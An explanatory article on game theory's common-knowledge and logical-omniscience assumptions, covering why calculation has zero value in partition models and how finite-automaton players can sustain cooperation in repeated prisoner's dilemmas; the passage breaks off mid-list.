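# Computation as information in game theory: the common-knowledge assumption and its limits for bounded players

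## What does game theory assume its players know?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which a person's outcome depends on other people's actions as well as her own. Two firms in a price war are playing a game in this sense, as are bidders at an auction. Each player has to guess what the others will do, so analysing a game requires an account of what the players know about costs and prices, the rules, and one another.

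The standard model of players' knowledge, which economists still use, took shape in the 1960s and 1970s and handles ignorance about the world well. A player can be uncertain about a rival's costs, or about what the rival thinks her own costs are. But she always knows every mathematical fact, meaning every truth that follows from definitions and that calculation alone can establish. For example, most people would need a computer to tell whether a particular forty-digit number is prime, but every player in the model already knows the answer, and knows that all the others know it too. This is a by-product of how the model represents knowledge more than a claim about people. Theories in which calculation takes effort, or in which its result can give a player new information, have to change some part of that representation.

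### Games and equilibrium

In its simplest form, a game is a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a table of payoffs. A strategy is a plan of action for every situation in which the player might have to act. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, and each player tries to maximize her expected payoff (the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A combination of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

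The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a problem from the economist Thomas Schelling. Liz and Robert lose each other in a department store with four floors, and they meet only if they pick the same floor. Both searching the second floor is an equilibrium, since either would miss the other by going elsewhere. The same is true of the other three floors, so the definition of equilibrium does not determine which floor they will choose. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. He therefore has to consider what she expects him to do, and then what she thinks he believes she expects.

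### States, cells and knowing

To keep track of such chains, game theorists begin with a list of states. A state describes one way things might be, in all the detail the model includes. An event is a set of states, so the event "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. Each player has an information partition, which divides the states into groups called cells. She cannot tell apart states in the same cell, so she learns only which cell contains the true state.

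A player knows an event at a state if the event contains her whole cell at that state. For example, if a player hears only whether a die roll is odd or even, her cells are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. If the die shows 4, she knows that the number is at least 2, because 2, 4 and 6 all qualify. She does not know that it is at least 3, even though it is, because she cannot rule out 2.

The knowledge operator, written K, turns an event E into the event that the player knows E:

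K(E) = the set of all states at which the player's cell lies inside E.

For the die, if E is "at least 2", then K(E) is {2, 4, 6}. K(E) is also a set of states, so one can apply another player's operator to it. K₁(K₂(E)) is the event that player 1 knows that player 2 knows E, and one can keep applying operators in this way without limit.

Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* sets out five rules that knowledge obeys when it is modeled with partitions. What a player knows is true. She knows "A and B" exactly when she knows A and knows B. She knows anything that is true in all states. If she knows something, she knows that she knows it, and if she does not know it, she knows that she does not. Conversely, any knowledge operator that obeys all five rules comes from some partition. The third rule is harmless when players are uncertain about dice, but it causes most of the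 problems when they are uncertain about arithmetic, because arithmetic truths hold in every state and the rule implies that players know them all.

### Common knowledge

An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know something without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each student arrives for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told her he would be late again. Nobody learns anything about the instructor, but now each student knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows.

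This definition sets infinitely many conditions, so nobody can check them one at a time. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) replaced them with a single test. The test merges cells of the two players' partitions only as far as needed for every merged cell to consist of whole cells of player 1 and also of whole cells of player 2. The result is the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, or their meet. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the entire merged cell that includes that state.

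We can build the merged cell by starting from the true state and adding every state that player 1 cannot tell from it. We then add every state that player 2 cannot tell from any of those, and keep alternating between the players until a full round adds nothing new. Each step corresponds to one more "knows that" in the definition by iteration. Player 1 knows that player 2 knows E only if E contains every cell of player 2 that overlaps player 1's cell. For the next layer of knowledge, E must also contain every cell of player 1 that overlaps those cells. An event that is common knowledge must therefore contain every state this process reaches, which is the merged cell.

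The paper has a small example with four states, α, β, γ and δ. The players have a common prior, meaning they all start from the same probabilities, here one quarter for each state. Player 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and Player 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Let A be an event that is true only in α and δ.

| True state | States player 1 considers possible | States player 2 considers possible | Is A true? | Player 1's probability of A | Player 2's probability of A |
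|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | α, β | α, β, γ | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| β | α, β | α, β, γ | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| γ | γ, δ | α, β, γ | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| δ | γ, δ | δ | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is α, and let E = {α, β, γ} be the event that player 2 puts the probability of A at 1/3. Player 1's cell, {α, β}, lies inside E, so she knows E. Player 2's cell, {α, β, γ}, also lies inside E, so he knows E. Player 1 also knows that player 2 knows E.

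But player 2 does not know that player 1 knows E, because he cannot rule out γ. In γ, player 1 could not rule out δ, where player 2's probability would be 1, so she would not know E. Merging the cells also shows that E is not common knowledge. Player 2's large cell joins {α, β} to γ, and player 1's cell joins γ to δ, so the finest common coarsening is a single cell containing all four states. That cell includes δ, which is not in E.

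Player 1's probability of A, by contrast, is 1/2 in every row. The event "player 1 puts the probability of A at 1/2" is therefore the set of all four states. That set contains the merged cell, so the event is common knowledge. Being true in every state is enough to make it common knowledge, even though nobody announced it and player 2 observed nothing that would tell him.

### Private information and types

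Aumann's players differ in what they have seen, but they share a model of the situation. In a real price war the firms may not even agree on what game they are in. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had already separated games of complete information, in which the players know the rules and everyone's payoffs, from games of incomplete information, in which some of them do not. (Perfect and imperfect information is a different distinction, about whether players can see earlier moves, including moves of chance. Poker players know the rules and cannot see each other's cards, so poker has complete but imperfect information.)

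Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, complained that game theory had dealt almost entirely with games with complete information. He attributed this to an infinite regress of beliefs. If firm 1 does not know firm 2's payoffs, its choice depends on what it believes about them. Its choice also depends on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's payoffs, and on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's beliefs about firm 2's payoffs. Modeling these beliefs directly requires an endless series of probability distributions over probability distributions.

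Harsanyi modeled players' uncertainty about each other as the result of a lottery. For example, two competing firms may each lack precise information about the other's costs and finances. In the model, chance makes four draws before the firms set prices. Two draws fix the costs and finances of each firm, and the other two fix how much each firm finds out about its rival. Each firm sees its own costs and its own state of information, but not its rival's, and both know the joint probability distribution of the four draws. The firms are then playing a game of complete but imperfect information, like poker, and the usual methods apply.

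In this construction, a player's type consists of everything private to her, including her payoffs, her resources and her information about others. A Bayesian game is one in which each player has a type drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. A strategy in such a game prescribes an action for each type the player might have, and a Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery gives what Harsanyi called a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game. This requires no new model of knowledge, because a state is one complete result of the lottery and a player's cell is the set of all results in which she has her actual type.

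Harsanyi also listed the ways information can be incomplete. Players may not know which physical outcome follows from their strategies, how someone values the outcomes, or which strategies someone has available. He showed that all of these reduce to ignorance of payoff functions. His list does not include a player who knows the payoff function but has not worked out what follows from it. Chess counts as a game of complete and perfect information, although no one has worked out how a perfectly played game ends.

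### What information is worth

If learning something means moving to a finer partition, we can calculate its value. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, review the standard calculation with an investor who can buy either a stock or a bond. The investor assigns probability 2/3 to state s₁ and 1/3 to state s₂. The bond pays 1 in both states, while the stock pays 3 in s₁ and loses 4 in s₂.

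Without further information, the stock has an expected payoff of (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × (−4) = 2/3. The bond is worth 1, so the investor buys the bond. Now suppose she can learn the state before she buys. In s₁ she will take the stock and get 3, and in s₂ she will take the bond and get 1. Before she learns the state, her expected payoff is therefore (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3. The value of the information is the increase in her expected payoff, 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

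For any partition into cells q, the general formula is:

value of information = Σ Pr(q) × (best expected payoff given q) − (best expected payoff without the information).

The sum runs over all the cells. For a single decision-maker it cannot be negative, since she can always ignore what she hears. It is positive only when some answer would change her choice. If the stock also paid 3 in s₂, she would buy it in either state, so learning the state would be worth nothing to her.

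### Which facts are common knowledge

Game theory allows facts about the world to be private, and Harsanyi's construction was designed to accommodate this. For example, a firm's rival may not know its costs. In Aumann's example, A is true in state α and neither player knows it. So "all true facts are common knowledge" is not literally true as a summary of these assumptions.

Game theorists do assume common knowledge of the rules of the game and the information structure, which consists of the list of states, the players' partitions and the prior. They need this assumption to say that player 1 knows that player 2 knows E, because that requires player 1 to know player 2's partition. Aumann noticed this and thought it harmless because a full description of a state includes who learns what in it, so a player who knows the list of states already knows the partitions.

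Dekel and Gul are less comfortable with this assumption. They put "knowledge" in quotation marks here because it is outside the model and no operator K describes it. They find the assumption natural in some cases. For example, two oil firms are each entitled to one soil sample from the same tract, and published experiments tell both firms how likely oil is and what samples to expect if it is there. The partitions then come from a physical procedure that everyone understands. But people often arrive with their beliefs already formed, and there was never a time when they were all in the same position.

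The choice of model can add assumptions about what the players know. Suppose we know only that player 1 knows some proposition p to be true and player 2 does not know whether it is. A two-state model and a four-state model both fit this description. In the two-state model, player 1 also knows that player 2 does not know whether p is true, but in the four-state model she does not, because she cannot exclude a state in which player 2 has found out. Treating either model as common knowledge therefore adds a fact that was not in the description.

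One remedy is to build the states out of complete and consistent lists of statements about the physical world and everything the players know about it and about one another. Dekel and Gul show that this works for every statement the chosen language can express. The model also has implications that the language cannot express, and they cite a result by Aviad Heifetz that no enlargement of the language fully removes this problem. They call this a limited worry in practice. The common prior troubles them more, since the construction supplies states and partitions but no probability distribution over the states. They see no good reason to assume a common prior without a real earlier stage at which everyone had the same information. The economist Robert Wilson made a similar distinction in 1987, in a passage that Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) quote in *Common Knowledge, Regained*. He credited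 game theory for its analysis of trading rules "that presumably are really common knowledge", and faulted it for treating one agent's probabilities about another's preferences as common knowledge too.

Common knowledge of a new fact is hard to reach by sending messages. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses found that if a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive and the receiver does not know when it was sent, its content never becomes common knowledge in the traditional sense. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players with any finite number of layers of "I know that you know", however large, can still face a very different strategic situation from players with common knowledge. Both difficulties come from communication, so unlimited computing power would not help.

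Mathematical facts are common knowledge without any message or separate assumption. If a number is prime, then, as Halpern and Pass point out, there can be no state in which it is not. The event "this number is prime" is therefore the set of all states, just like the event that player 1's probability is 1/2 in Aumann's example. It contains every cell of every partition, and every merged cell too, so it is common knowledge among any players, including those who have never heard of prime numbers. An investor who learns such a fact, which is true in both s₁ and s₂, still has both states in a single cell. She buys the bond as before, so the value-of-information formula gives 1 − 1 = 0.

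## Why is the result of a calculation never news in the standard model?

In a model built from states and partitions, no one gains anything from a calculation. The investor who gains nothing from learning that a number is prime is one example. The merged-cell test is enough to show that mathematical facts are common knowledge in such a model. A layer-by-layer proof also shows that the result relies on few assumptions, which is why it still holds after many changes to the model.

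### The proof

For example, 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers (83 × 97). Let Ω be the set of all states in the model and K*(F) the event that every player knows F.

1. The event "8,051 is composite" contains every state, so it is Ω.
2. At any state, a player's cell is a set of states, so it lies inside Ω. Player 1 therefore knows Ω at every state, or K₁(Ω) = Ω, and the same goes for all the others.
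3. Since each player knows Ω at every state, K*(Ω) = Ω.
4. "Everyone knows that everyone knows" means applying K* to K*(Ω). But K*(Ω) is just Ω, so the result is Ω again. If n layers of "everyone knows" lead back to Ω, so do n + 1.
5. Every layer therefore holds at every state, which is what common knowledge requires.

Lederman, in the dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge*, calls this "an easy induction". The induction uses no probabilities. It requires only that whatever a player considers possible is one of the model's states, so the cells don't have to form a partition. The result therefore still holds if a theorist drops the rule that players know what they do not know.

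This also holds in neighborhood models, a more drastic change in which the modeler lists directly which events a player knows instead of deriving them from a cell. Such a player can know A and know B without knowing "A and B". But an event is still a set of states, so statements that are true in exactly the same states are the same event. "8,051 is composite", Fermat's Last Theorem and "it is raining or it is not" are all true in every state, so the model treats them as one event. As Lederman points out about truths of logic, nearly everyone knows some trivial one, and a player who knows one of them in these models knows them all.

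### Logical omniscience

Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for knowing every logical truth and every consequence of what one knows. The proof shows that players know every logical truth. They also know the consequences of what they know, which follows from the definition of knowledge. If event A lies inside event B, any cell inside A is also inside B, so a player who knows A also knows B.

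Suppose a dealer draws a numbered card. "The number on the card is composite" is an ordinary event, true in some states and false in others, and a player who has not seen the card does not know whether it is true. When she looks and sees 8,051, her cell contains only states in which the card shows 8,051. The number is composite in all of them, so she learns that it is composite as soon as she reads it. Most people would need time to work that out, and the model cannot represent what they know when they have read the number but cannot yet tell whether it is composite.

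Hardly anyone defends this assumption as a description of people. Lederman reports that nearly all philosophers reject it, and that economists and computer scientists, who tolerate more idealization, also recognize that it is too strong.

### Why a calculation is worth zero

The card also shows how to extend the investor's result from fixed truths to any calculation a player might make. A calculation uses only what the player has already seen, and she has seen the same thing in every state of her cell, so the answer is the same in all of them. Splitting the cell by the answer therefore leaves it whole, and her partition is the same after the calculation as before.

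Let V(q) be her best expected payoff when she knows that the true state is in cell q. The value of the calculation is then

Σ Pr(q) × V(q) − Σ Pr(q) × V(q) = 0,

because both sums run over the same cells. If the calculation costs her anything, she is worse off by exactly that cost, so a standard player would never pay for a calculator.

With several players, ordinary information can have negative value, since a player may be worse off when her rivals know she has it. A calculation cannot hurt her in this way because it changes nobody's partition, so the players face the same game as before.

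### The primality bet

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives an example in which this looks wrong. A player receives a random odd number n binary digits long. She can say "prime", say "composite", or pass. A right answer earns her $2, a wrong one costs her $1,000, and passing earns her $1.

In standard theory she knows the answer as soon as she sees the number, so she gives it and collects $2. This is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-person game, however large n is. Halpern and Pass find it reasonable for short numbers, but they expect most people to pass on long ones, because the effort of finding the answer would eventually outweigh the extra dollar for getting it right.

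Someone who cannot do the calculation could still guess. If she is right with probability p, guessing beats passing when

2p − 1,000(1 − p) > 1,

which means that p must exceed 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. It is not enough to know that primes are rare. About one in 35 odd numbers with 100 binary digits is prime, so a player who always said "composite" would lose about $27 per round on average.

The example is weaker for very long numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and from roughly 2,900 binary digits, guessing "composite" without testing the number is right often enough to beat passing. Below that length, an ordinary computer can test the number very quickly. The case for passing is therefore strongest for a player with only pencil and paper. Making primes and composites equally likely would remove the advantage of guessing blindly, and passing would then be the better choice for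 computers too, given long enough numbers.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of personal probability, raised a similar worry in 1967. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Suppose she can win $10 by naming the digit correctly, and computing it would cost $50. She would sensibly name any digit and treat the bet as worth about $1. But "the digit is 7" is true either in every state or in none, so its probability has to be 1 or 0, and she violates the axioms by assigning 1/10 to each digit. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox.

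The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem is general and concerns logical consequence too. Treating mathematics as a special subject with its own rules would therefore not help. The theory requires an accountant who has read every entry in a ledger to be certain of the total, even if she has not added the entries up. She is in the same position as Savage's gambler, although the total is a fact about a particular business rather than about mathematics.

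### Strategies that nobody could compute

Even if a modeler found a way to leave a player uncertain whether her number is prime, she would still win the bet every time, because game theorists let a strategy in a Bayesian game be any function from types to actions. Her type here is the number she receives, and one such function assigns "prime" to all the primes and "composite" to everything else. It earns $2 whatever the number, so it is her best strategy, and the definition places no conditions on how she would carry it out. As Halpern and Pass point out, the standard model implicitly ignores the resources needed to compute a strategy. In their alternative, players choose programs, and payoffs depend on the resources the programs use.

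The definition even allows functions that no program can compute. Suppose the player is given the text of a computer program instead of a number, and bets on whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure answers this question correctly for every program. A function that assigns the right answer to each program still exists, so in standard theory the player collects her $2.

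Chess has the same feature. Its rules end games that go on too long, so a game can go in only finitely many ways. In principle, we can then solve it by backward induction, which means working back from the end. We first mark every final position as a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. Then we go back one move. If it is White's turn and some move leads to a position marked as a White win, we mark the current position as a White win. If no move does that but some move leads to a draw, we mark it as a draw, and otherwise as a Black win. We treat Black's turns in the same way. Repeating this eventually marks the opening position, so either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. This is Zermelo's theorem, named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

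The mark the opening position receives is a mathematical fact. In the standard model it is common knowledge before the first move, and each player also has a strategy that secures her at least that result, so two such players would have little reason to play. Computers have completed the procedure for endings with seven or fewer pieces, but nobody has done it for the opening position, which has 32, so even the strongest programs play from there without a proof of what the result should be.

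### Working out what the other player will do

Knowing all of mathematics is not enough to predict what an opponent will do, so game theorists also need to assume that players can follow one another's reasoning. In *Algorithmic knowledge and game theory*, Binmore and Shin (2011) examine what players know about the results of other players' reasoning, as distinct from what they know about an opponent's cards or preferences.

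Traditional game theorists take for granted that rational players can replicate their opponents' reasoning, which lets them use arguments of the form "if I think that he thinks that I think". They used to express this by saying that the players' perfect rationality is common knowledge. Binmore and Shin note that some call this the "implicit axiom" of game theory, and Binmore and Shin themselves find it hard to say what it means. One difficulty is that formal definitions of common knowledge apply to events, and events can't be defined without a set of states.

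Some results depend directly on the axiom. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains one that Aumann proved for finite games in which players see all earlier moves (as in chess) and there are no relevant ties, which means roughly that a player is never indifferent between outcomes that her choice could lead to. If the players' rationality is common knowledge in such a game, they reach the outcome that backward induction gives. Dekel and Gul dispute the reasoning behind backward induction, because it requires a player to remain certain that his opponent is rational even after she makes a move that a rational player was not supposed to make. They disagree with its defenders about what players should believe after such a surprise, but both sides assume that players can work back through the whole game, however large it is.

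The ability to replicate reasoning can also cause trouble. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that logical omniscience leads to contradictions when a player's surroundings can contain a description of the player herself, as they can in games, because the other players are predicting her. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If each could compute the other's choice before choosing, the first would copy it and the second would do the opposite, and they cannot both succeed. In the usual solution both players choose at random, so each can work out the other's probabilities but not the other's actual choice.

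### Does a complete description of each state help?

Aumann held that treating the partitions as common knowledge loses no generality, since a full list of states already contains them. Dekel and Gul observe that this argument works only if the list itself is common knowledge. They also object that Aumann showed neither that a complete model exists nor how to build a commonly known one from a situation in which people have different information.

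Their remedy, which builds states out of lists of sentences, answers much of this objection where players are uncertain about the world, but it cannot accommodate players who are uncertain about logic. A consistent list must include every sentence that is true in every state, and if two sentences are provably equivalent, a player who knows one must know the other. Suppose a formula links a hundred simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and is true whichever of the hundred are true. Checking every case would mean going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Yet a list on which some player does not know the formula counts as inconsistent, so it is not a state, and the descriptions are complete only for players who have already finished all their reasoning.

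A modeler's assumptions about the players also become common knowledge if she imposes them in every state. For example, if she assumes that everyone updates their probabilities correctly in every state, then by the proof above it is common knowledge that they do. Lederman objects that, on many views, how people form beliefs is a contingent matter of psychology, which the people themselves need not know. The modeler also cannot tell whether a result depends on the players reasoning well or on their common knowledge that they do. According to Aumann's agreement theorem, players with a common prior cannot have different probabilities for an event when those probabilities are common knowledge. Lederman constructs counterexamples to this theorem by imposing assumptions like correct updating only at the actual state.

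### Two defenses

The usual defense of this is that models are supposed to simplify. Lederman argues that common knowledge explains much less of human behavior than most theorists think, but accepts that models that rely heavily on it can show the structure of a situation very clearly. The defense is convincing when the calculations are easy and are not what the model is meant to study. For example, an account of Liz and Robert in the department store would not improve if it assumed they had trouble counting to four.

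The defense also holds when omniscience makes a claim harder to establish, which is why Lederman's counterexamples use logically omniscient players. Such players make no mistakes in logic, so any disagreement between them must have another cause. The defense fails when people cannot act on an answer because it is too hard to calculate. Many codes are secure only because an eavesdropper cannot factor a large number in any reasonable time. A standard player who saw the number would know its factors, so in the standard model there would be no reason to use the code.

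Another defense is that players have learned the answers through experience. In their own model, Halpern and Pass assume that players know how every program behaves and which one is best to use, and they consider this assumption appropriate when players have had enough experience, through experiment or theoretical analysis. The same argument could be made for the standard model, and it is a good one when players face the same problem repeatedly. A bidder who enters the same kind of auction every week may discover by trial which bid does best, without deriving it.

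The primality bet is a harder case. There are 2⁹⁸ odd numbers with exactly 100 binary digits, so a player will almost certainly never receive the same one twice, and remembering earlier answers will not give her the next one. She could still learn from experience which strategy earns more. With only pencil and paper, she will learn to pass, whereas in standard theory she should always answer.

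## What happens when players are machines of limited size?

In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that economists should stop modeling people as if they could compare every option and pick the best. He wanted models of people with realistic computing capacities, such as someone who looks through the options until she finds one that is good enough. His ideas were widely recognized but had little effect on economic theory. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) attributed this to the difficulty of fitting procedures of thought into formal models and the lack of a single natural theory of those procedures. He preferred to analyze somewhat artificial models that capture part of the problem rather than wait for such a theory.

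Rubinstein's model replaces a player's strategy with a very simple computer. Halpern and Pass point out that theorists have used these computers in two ways. Abraham Neyman, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), limited the computer's size. Rubinstein let players choose a computer of any size but gave them an incentive to keep it small. Neyman's limit makes cooperation possible in a game where standard theory rules it out, while Rubinstein's incentive eliminates many outcomes that standard theory allows.

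### Strategies as small machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, one of which is its starting state. (These are unrelated to the states in a model of knowledge.) The machine's current state determines the action it takes. Its next state depends on its current state and on what the opponent has just done. The current state is the machine's only memory of earlier rounds. The size of the automaton is its number of states.

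Two well-known strategies for repeated games need only two states each. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Friendly (start) | cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
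| Tit for tat | Punishing | defect | Friendly | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Friendly (start) | cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Punishing | defect | Punishing | Punishing |

The machines differ only in which state follows Punishing when the opponent cooperates. Suppose the opponent defects in round 2 and cooperates in every other round. Both machines cooperate in rounds 1 and 2 and defect in round 3. From round 4 on, tit for tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. Punishing for exactly three rounds and then forgiving takes four states, one friendly and one for each round of punishment, because the machine can keep count only by changing state.

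### The argument for constant defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. If both defect, though, they get 1 each instead of 3.

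Now suppose they play 100 rounds and both know the number. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in all 100.

This is backward induction, and it is open to Dekel and Gul's objection about what players should believe after a move that was never supposed to happen. Another argument avoids the objection and shows that no Nash equilibrium of the game contains any cooperation. If an equilibrium did contain cooperation, there would be a last round in which at least one player cooperated. That player could defect in that round and every later one. She would gain a point in that round and lose nothing afterward, because her opponent was already going to defect in all the remaining rounds. She would therefore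 have a better strategy, so the original strategies could not be an equilibrium.

In experiments, however, players commonly achieve some cooperation, according to *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). The paper explains this by incomplete information, meaning players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behavior. Neyman's explanation does not require this uncertainty.

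### Too small to count

Suppose your opponent plays tit for tat for 100 rounds. If you always cooperate, you earn 300 points. The only way to do better is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301. Defecting earlier gains a point in that round, but your opponent retaliates in the next, where you earn 0 if you go back to cooperating or 1 if you keep defecting, instead of 3.

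Defecting only in round 100 requires a machine with 100 states. The opponent cooperates every time, so the machine receives the same input in every round and only its own state can keep track of the round. If it returned to an earlier state during the first 100 rounds, it would repeat a loop in which it always cooperates, so it would cooperate in round 100 as well. With a limit of 2 to 99 states per machine, neither player can improve on tit for tat, so two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium and cooperate in all 100 rounds.

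The argument against cooperation fails here because it assumes that a player can change her move in the last cooperative round without changing any other move. She knows she would like to do this, but no machine within the size limit can do it.

### Neyman's theorem

That equilibrium is fragile, since one more state destroys it. Neyman proved something much stronger, that cooperation is possible even when the machines have far more states than the game has rounds. His later survey, Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the theorem as follows. Let T be the number of rounds and m₁ and m₂ the largest sizes the two players may use. For every positive integer k there is a number T₀ such that, if T is at least T₀ and

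T^(1/k) ≤ m₁, m₂ ≤ T^k,

then the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. The players in this equilibrium choose their machines at random.

With the payoffs above and k = 10, each player gets at least 2.9 per round, and the machines may have up to T¹⁰ states. The theorem does not specify how large T₀ is, so it does not guarantee this result for a game of any particular length.

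Machines of that size could easily count to T, so the equilibrium has to fill their memory with something else. Rubinstein (2021) explains in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* that the machines must first follow a string of moves, "a password to heaven", which takes up the states they would need to recognize that the end is near.

In a simplified version, the game has a million rounds and each machine may have a trillion states. Each machine opens by playing a password of 30 moves, which its owner picked at random. From then on, the opponent has to play that password back at regular intervals and cooperate in between. If the opponent gets the password wrong, the machine defects for the rest of the game.

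A machine has to handle all 2³⁰ possible passwords, or about 1.07 billion, and store which one it received, so each password needs its own block of states. Dividing a trillion states among 1.07 billion blocks leaves about 930 for each. That is far too few to count to a million, but enough for a cycle of 930 rounds in which the players exchange passwords for 30 rounds, cooperate for 900, and average about 2.97 points.

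A player could make room for counting by giving up on some passwords. But counting to the end after even one password takes about a million states, which would use up the blocks of more than a thousand others. If that one password came up, she would gain a point or so at the end of the game. If any of the thousand came up, she would lose about two points per round for most of it. (A full proof also has to make all passwords equally attractive to send, which this sketch ignores.)

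The example also suggests how large the machines may be. A password that fills m states has about log₂ m moves, so it is short compared with the game as long as log m is small compared with T. Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality (extended abstract)*, extended the result to limits of this kind. According to Neyman's survey, their theorem allows any limit that grows with T but more slowly than exponentially, and only one of the two machines has to obey it. The theorem applies to any two-player game whose payoffs are rational numbers, not just the prisoner's dilemma. The players' average payoffs in equilibrium can then be close to those of any single-round outcome that gives each player more than the opponent could hold them to. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends this to averages over several outcomes.

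These results no longer hold when the number of states grows exponentially in T. A machine with 2ᵀ states can be in a different state for every sequence of moves its opponent might have made, so it can carry out any strategy. Both players then defect throughout, as in the standard result.

A similar limit applies to predicting an opponent. In a repeated version of the earlier heads-or-tails game, a player with n states can draw a random sequence of n choices and repeat it forever. An opponent with a larger machine could exploit the sequence by identifying it, but there are 2ⁿ possible sequences. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the larger machine gains almost nothing in the long run unless it is exponentially larger. If it is large enough, it can win almost every round.

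Neyman's theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it. Two one-state machines that always defect are in equilibrium at every size limit, since neither player can gain by changing alone. Long games also have equilibria with almost every average payoff between those of constant defection and full cooperation, including some where one player does barely better than under constant defection. Cooperation is also possible when only one player is an automaton. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) makes the other player a perceptron, a machine that decides by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and shows that there is an equilibrium with cooperation in almost all rounds, given suitable limits on complexity.

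### When every state has a cost

In Neyman's model, adding states doesn't reduce a player's payoff as long as she stays within the limit. Rubinstein instead deducted a small amount from her payoff in every round for each state of her machine, whether or not she uses it. He studied the case in which the deduction is so small that it only breaks ties. A player first maximizes her average payoff from the game, and if several machines achieve the same average, she prefers the smallest. The game goes on forever, so backward induction has no last round to start from.

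Without the fee, the folk theorem applies. Any pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players can produce it by mixing the four outcomes in some proportion and each gets at least 1, which a player can secure by always defecting. The players follow an agreed cycle of moves, and if one departs from it, the other defects forever. On a graph with one player's average on each axis, these payoffs fill a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔). Requiring players to use automata changes little, since a finite machine can carry out any such cycle and its punishment.

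With the fee, a pair of grim-trigger machines is no longer an equilibrium. The two machines cooperate forever, so neither ever enters its Punishing state. A player can delete that state, which leaves a one-state machine that always cooperates. She still gets 3 per round, and her fee is smaller. But her opponent can then switch to constant defection and get 4 per round, because her machine can no longer punish him. A pair of tit-for-tat machines is not an equilibrium either, because each has a defecting state that it never uses against the other.

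A machine can keep a threat only if it also uses the threatening state when it isn't punishing anyone. Rubinstein gives an example in which two players take turns cooperating. Each machine has a Take state, in which it defects, and a Give state, in which it cooperates. It always moves from Give to Take, but it leaves Take only after the opponent has cooperated. If one machine starts in Take and the other in Give, they alternate, and each player's payoff averages 2. If a player refuses to cooperate when its turn comes, the other machine stays in Take, so punishment requires no extra state.

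Another pair of machines reaches full cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Both start in a Showoff state, in which they defect, and switch to cooperating only if the opponent has defected too. They then cooperate forever, but either would return to Showoff if the other defected. Each player averages 3 and would do worse with a one-state machine. Against this opponent, a machine that always defects averages only 2½, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

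Whether this counts as a solution depends on when players may drop states from their machines. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein required each machine to be optimal at every stage of the game. A player would therefore drop the Showoff state once it had served its purpose in round 1, and the cooperation it protected would collapse. The only solutions left are constant defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) let players choose a machine only once, at the start, so they keep the Showoff state. Even so, the equilibrium payoffs shrink from the quadrilateral to two crossing line segments, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1).

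Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A player facing a machine with m states never needs more than m states herself, because she can choose one best action for each state the opponent's machine might be in. Equilibrium machines must therefore be the same size.
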